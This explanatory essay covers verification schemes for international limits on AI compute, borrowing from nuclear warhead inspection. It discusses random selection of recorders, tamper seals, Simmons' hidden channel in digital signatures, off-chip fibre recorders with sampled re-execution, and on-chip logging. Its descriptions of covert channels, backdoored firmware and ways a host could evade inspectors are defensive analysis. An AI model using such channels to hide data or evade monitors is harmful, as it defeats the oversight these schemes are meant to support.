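Designers of inspection equipment have long known that it should be simple. Geelhood's *Design guidelines for authentication* (2001) recommended a minimal operating system, or none, and hardware without unnecessary functions. Yet a later American system ran Windows XP, and Kütt and Glaser's first prototype, from 2015, ran Linux on a fast modern board with a proprietary processor.

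Kütt and Glaser used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, for their second prototype. Its processor, the MOS 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, less than a thousandth of the number in Caliptra's logic. Hobbyists have photographed the whole chip and reconstructed its circuit, and others have built a large working copy from separate transistors. Kütt and Glaser's program is only about 4,000 bytes long.

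The chip's age matters as much as its simplicity, because its designers could hardly have planted a backdoor to defeat a warhead inspection that nobody had yet imagined. The processor is also so small that it has little spare capacity for hiding one now.

The prototype sorts gamma rays into 12 energy ranges and compares the counts with a template:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Mᵢ is the number of gamma rays measured in range i, and Tᵢ is the number in the template. If the template has 20,000 in one range and the detector finds 20,400, that range adds 400² / 20,000 = 8 to the total. Kütt and Glaser set the limit for a pass at 100. They took 150 measurements of a cobalt-60 source that matched the template and 150 with a weak caesium-137 source added. The results fell into two clearly separate groups. Each measurement took two to three minutes.

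The old hardware had drawbacks. The computer needs about 50 microseconds to process each gamma ray and misses any others that arrive in that time, so it works best at around 2,000 a second. That is fast enough for this comparison, but the computer might be too slow for a more demanding analysis. The team also had to design two new circuit cards, which use modern parts such as a ready-made high-voltage supply. Inspectors would have to trust or replace those parts.

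They would also need evidence that the 6502 in the machine was a genuine old one. Factories still make the chip, so a host could put a new circuit in an old package. Kütt and Glaser suggest X-ray microscopy or proof of the chip's age. Checking a 6502 would still be far easier than checking an accelerator, because the 6502's features are thousands of nanometres wide.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the role of digital electronics further. *Passive high explosive neutron inspection (PHENIX)* describes an analog information barrier. In *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, Philippe and d'Errico (2020) developed a sensor that relies on neither trusted electronics nor cryptographic keys.

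Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that thirty years of work had not produced a system that a host would allow near a real warhead and an inspector would also trust. The detectors worked, but nobody had found a way to make both parties trust the electronics. This is discouraging for efforts to solve the same problem in an accelerator with billions of transistors.

### Designing together and choosing at random

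MacArthur and colleagues recommend that both parties design the device, since either can veto a design it dislikes. Neither should be able to include a "black box", a part the other doesn't fully understand. MacArthur and colleagues' lists of what each party wants from a design are nearly the same. Both parties want simple, separate modules, complete documentation and parts they can inspect.

Joint design doesn't settle who handles the device last. Their answer is to make several copies and let the inspector choose among them at random. Suppose a Chinese inspector and an American host have designed a small recorder that measures the power used in a data centre:

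1. The host has ten identical recorders built and certifies them all in private, checking for hidden transmitters and anything else that could leak secrets.
2. It presents the ten recorders, numbered 1 to 10. The inspectors draw numbers in front of both parties. Recorder 7 will go into the data centre, and recorders 2 and 9 will go to Beijing.
3. Both parties put their seals on the other seven, which become spares.
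4. The inspectors seal recorder 7 and watch it until it is in place. Other inspectors take recorders 2 and 9 home.
5. In Beijing, engineers take the two recorders apart, compare every part with the agreed design and read out the software.
6. Both parties test recorder 7 in the data centre with a known electrical load, then start using it.

The host was the last to work on recorder 7 in private, so it can be confident that China added nothing. China can take recorders 2 and 9 apart freely because they have never measured anything secret. If those two match the design, recorder 7 probably does too.

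If the host has altered one recorder, it has a 10% chance that the inspectors install that one, and a 20% chance that they take it home and catch the host. Its best chance comes from altering three. The probability that the inspectors install an altered recorder and take home two clean ones is then

(3/10) × (7/9) × (6/8) = 17.5%

But the host also has a 53% chance of being caught. If it needs to fool the inspectors in five data centres, each with its own draw, its chance of succeeding in all five is about 1 in 6,000. These figures assume the engineers in Beijing would notice any alteration, which is more likely if the recorder uses old chips with large features.

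### Seals and the months between visits

*Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* (MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, 2010) warns that many people treat random selection as a cure-all. Random selection gives inspectors more time and better access to take a device apart, but they must also show that nobody changed or swapped either device after the draw. Small modules are easier to take home but harder to keep track of.

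The problem is probably worse for AI, because a recorder in a data centre has to run for months, mostly while inspectors are away. A warhead measurement lasts minutes or hours, and inspectors can stay nearby.

Seals help inspectors notice tampering. One kind runs a bundle of optical fibres through a latch and cuts some of them at random when it closes, which leaves a pattern of light that is hard to copy. The inspectors photograph the pattern and compare it on the next visit. But Johnston (2006) argues in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals* that any seal can be defeated, and that makers and users greatly overestimate how hard their seals are to defeat. Inspectors would therefore want cameras or guards as well.

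If an AI recorder measures only power or a total number of operations, and its memory keeps nothing sensitive when switched off, the host might let the inspectors replace it with one of the sealed spares and take the used one home to check for tampering. A host would be much less likely to let them take home a detector that had been used on a warhead.

### Simmons and the missile silos

The recorder's signatures could also leak secrets through the kind of hidden channel that Gustavus Simmons discovered while working on treaty monitoring. By his account, in 1978 the United States was considering a plan to let the Soviet Union check how many of 1,000 silos contained Minuteman missiles without learning which ones. Each report would carry a digital signature that the Americans could check but not forge.

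Simmons realised that the signatures themselves could carry a hidden message. Suppose a device can sign each report in two valid ways. A dishonest device can use one signature to mean 0 and the other to mean 1, and either one will pass verification. Ten reports can then carry ten hidden bits, enough to identify one silo among 1,024. Some later signature schemes can hide a couple of hundred bits in a single signature, so a logger could leak a 256-bit encryption key in two hourly entries.

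Simmons wrote his account about 20 years after the events, and some of the history may be wrong. ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) relays a reader's objection that SALT II did not require cuts in Minuteman missiles, and suggests Simmons may have confused them with the MX Peacekeeper. The flaw in the signatures doesn't depend on which missile it was.

The general remedy is to leave the signer no choices in the signature or in the format and timing of each message. If a signature scheme needs a random number, the host can sometimes help choose it. The device first commits to a number by sending a value that fixes it without revealing it. The host then sends a second number, and the device must use the sum of the two as the random number in its signature. With a suitable scheme, the host can check that the device did so without learning the key.

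The device can still leak a little information through deliberate failures, since a missing message can stand for 1 and a normal message for 0. The parties can agree on how many failures they will tolerate before they investigate.

### Recorders outside the accelerator

Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that researchers should largely give up on chips that two rival states can both trust. The working paper, from the American non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead proposes recording the data entering and leaving groups of accelerators, and later repeating a sample of the work on other machines. Vendors wouldn't have to change or publish their firmware.

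The host would arrange its accelerators in groups of perhaps a few hundred, with each group connected to the outside only by monitored optical fibres. On each fibre, a fused-glass splitter would send a copy of the light to a recorder that runs no software. The recorder's fixed circuits would compute a digest of each batch of data and send only the digest to the inspector, while the host would keep the data. The digests would commit the host to what passed through the fibre without revealing it.

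The design gives the recorder very few ways to hide a message in its output. The host gets a copy of everything the recorder sends and can recompute every digest. The recorder doesn't add timestamps, because their last digits could carry hidden data, so each party notes when the digests arrive. The host's equipment retransmits the digests at fixed or random times, and another splitter lets the recorder confirm that the host hasn't altered them.

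A recorder like this couldn't use a 6502, because the chip runs at only a million clock cycles a second and a 400-gigabit-per-second fibre delivers 50 billion bytes in that time. Fast recorders need modern chips, so Cankaya suggests having several chips from different suppliers compute the same digests, then comparing the results. A power recorder could use a very old processor, because it needs only a few readings a second.

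### Repeating a sample of the work

Weeks or months later, the inspector can pick some of the digests at random. The host then has to feed the matching data into an isolated room in its own data centre. The room contains at least three sets of computers. The host trusts one, the inspector trusts another, and a third party supplies the third. Each set checks the data against the digests and repeats the calculation. A result leaves the room only if all the sets agree.

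Suppose the host declares that it answered a customer's question with an approved model, but it used a secret one. When the computers run the approved model on the same question, they get a different answer from the one that passed through the fibre, and the inspector learns that something is wrong. The inspector never sees the question, the answer or the model.

The repeated calculation has to match to the last bit, but computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. The host therefore has to record the type of chip, the exact model and software, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya says that only the number of requests processed together changes during normal use of a model, so the record can be short.

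Each party can even use accelerators it doesn't trust for the heavy arithmetic. A small trusted computer gives the accelerator the computation to run but not the result the host reported, then compares the two results itself. An accelerator with a backdoor can't copy the reported result, because it never receives that result.

Both sides need to trust only the optical splitters, one-way links and enclosures, which contain no digital logic. They can examine these parts under a microscope or take them to a laboratory at short notice. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to be ready to install within weeks or months.

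Those are targets for a system that does not exist yet. Cankaya lists many open problems, including how to install and power the equipment securely and how to raise an alarm when the computers disagree. Nobody has yet built a fixed-circuit version of one important part, a filter that removes hidden signals from network traffic.

Guards and sensors would also have to stop the host from communicating with its accelerators by other routes, such as radio or the power lines. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep these hidden channels below a few kilobits a second, but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but the channel could still carry about 60 tokens (word fragments) a second, enough for a secret model to hold one or two conversations. The limit would therefore do more to prevent large-scale cheating than to prevent small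 but valuable uses.

The isolated room is also a risk for the host, because the inspector's computers would process the host's models and its customers' data. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. The room might need only three racks of equipment, so the host could guard it closely. Even so, some hosts would probably prefer a small logger that sends one rounded number an hour.

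### The case for logging on the chip

Supporters of on-chip logging can reply that a device on a fibre records only what passes through it. It can't directly count the arithmetic inside a group of accelerators, and most of the data in a training run may never leave the group. To monitor training, Cankaya would need much larger groups or recorders on the faster links between chips, which are harder to tap.

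Baker and colleagues rate on-chip features highest for transparency and expect that they could eventually leave the smallest margins of error. Some versions are already common because they also protect customers from hackers. Untrusted suppliers remain a problem for on-chip features. Off-chip devices also have problems, because the strongest network recorders would need redesigned hardware next to the accelerators, and repeating the accelerators' work to check it would probably need separate trusted computers.

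An on-chip logger could also work in places that inspectors rarely visit. The off-chip system needs guards, sealed rooms and control over every cable, which is feasible in a few large data centres but much less feasible across hundreds of small ones.

Cankaya mainly objects that a total count of operations reveals too little. Two companies could each do 10²⁴ operations, one to answer customers' questions and the other to plan cyberattacks, and their logs would look the same. This objection is strong if an agreement restricts how companies use AI, but if the agreement only limits the size of training runs, an accurate count is most of what the inspector needs.

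| | On-chip log | Network recorder and repeated work | Power recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Operations, memory use and traffic on each chip | Data entering and leaving a group of chips, and whether sampled results came from the declared model | Electricity used |
| What it can miss | The purpose of the work | Work whose results never cross a monitored fibre | The kind of work, and small amounts of hidden work |
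| What the inspector must trust | The vendor's chip and firmware | The guards, the optical parts and the inspector's own computers | The meter, its seals and the wiring |
| Does it work with today's accelerators? | Only with the vendor's help | In principle | Yes |

An inspector could also check the log by rerunning some of the work. The host would list everything an accelerator did in an hour, and the inspector would rerun a random sample of the list to test it, then add up the operations listed. If the list came to 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations and the log showed 1.8 × 10¹⁸, the inspector would know that the list or the log was false without reading any firmware. The inspector would choose which hours to check only after the chip had signed its entries, so a hidden trigger in the firmware couldn't avoid those hours.
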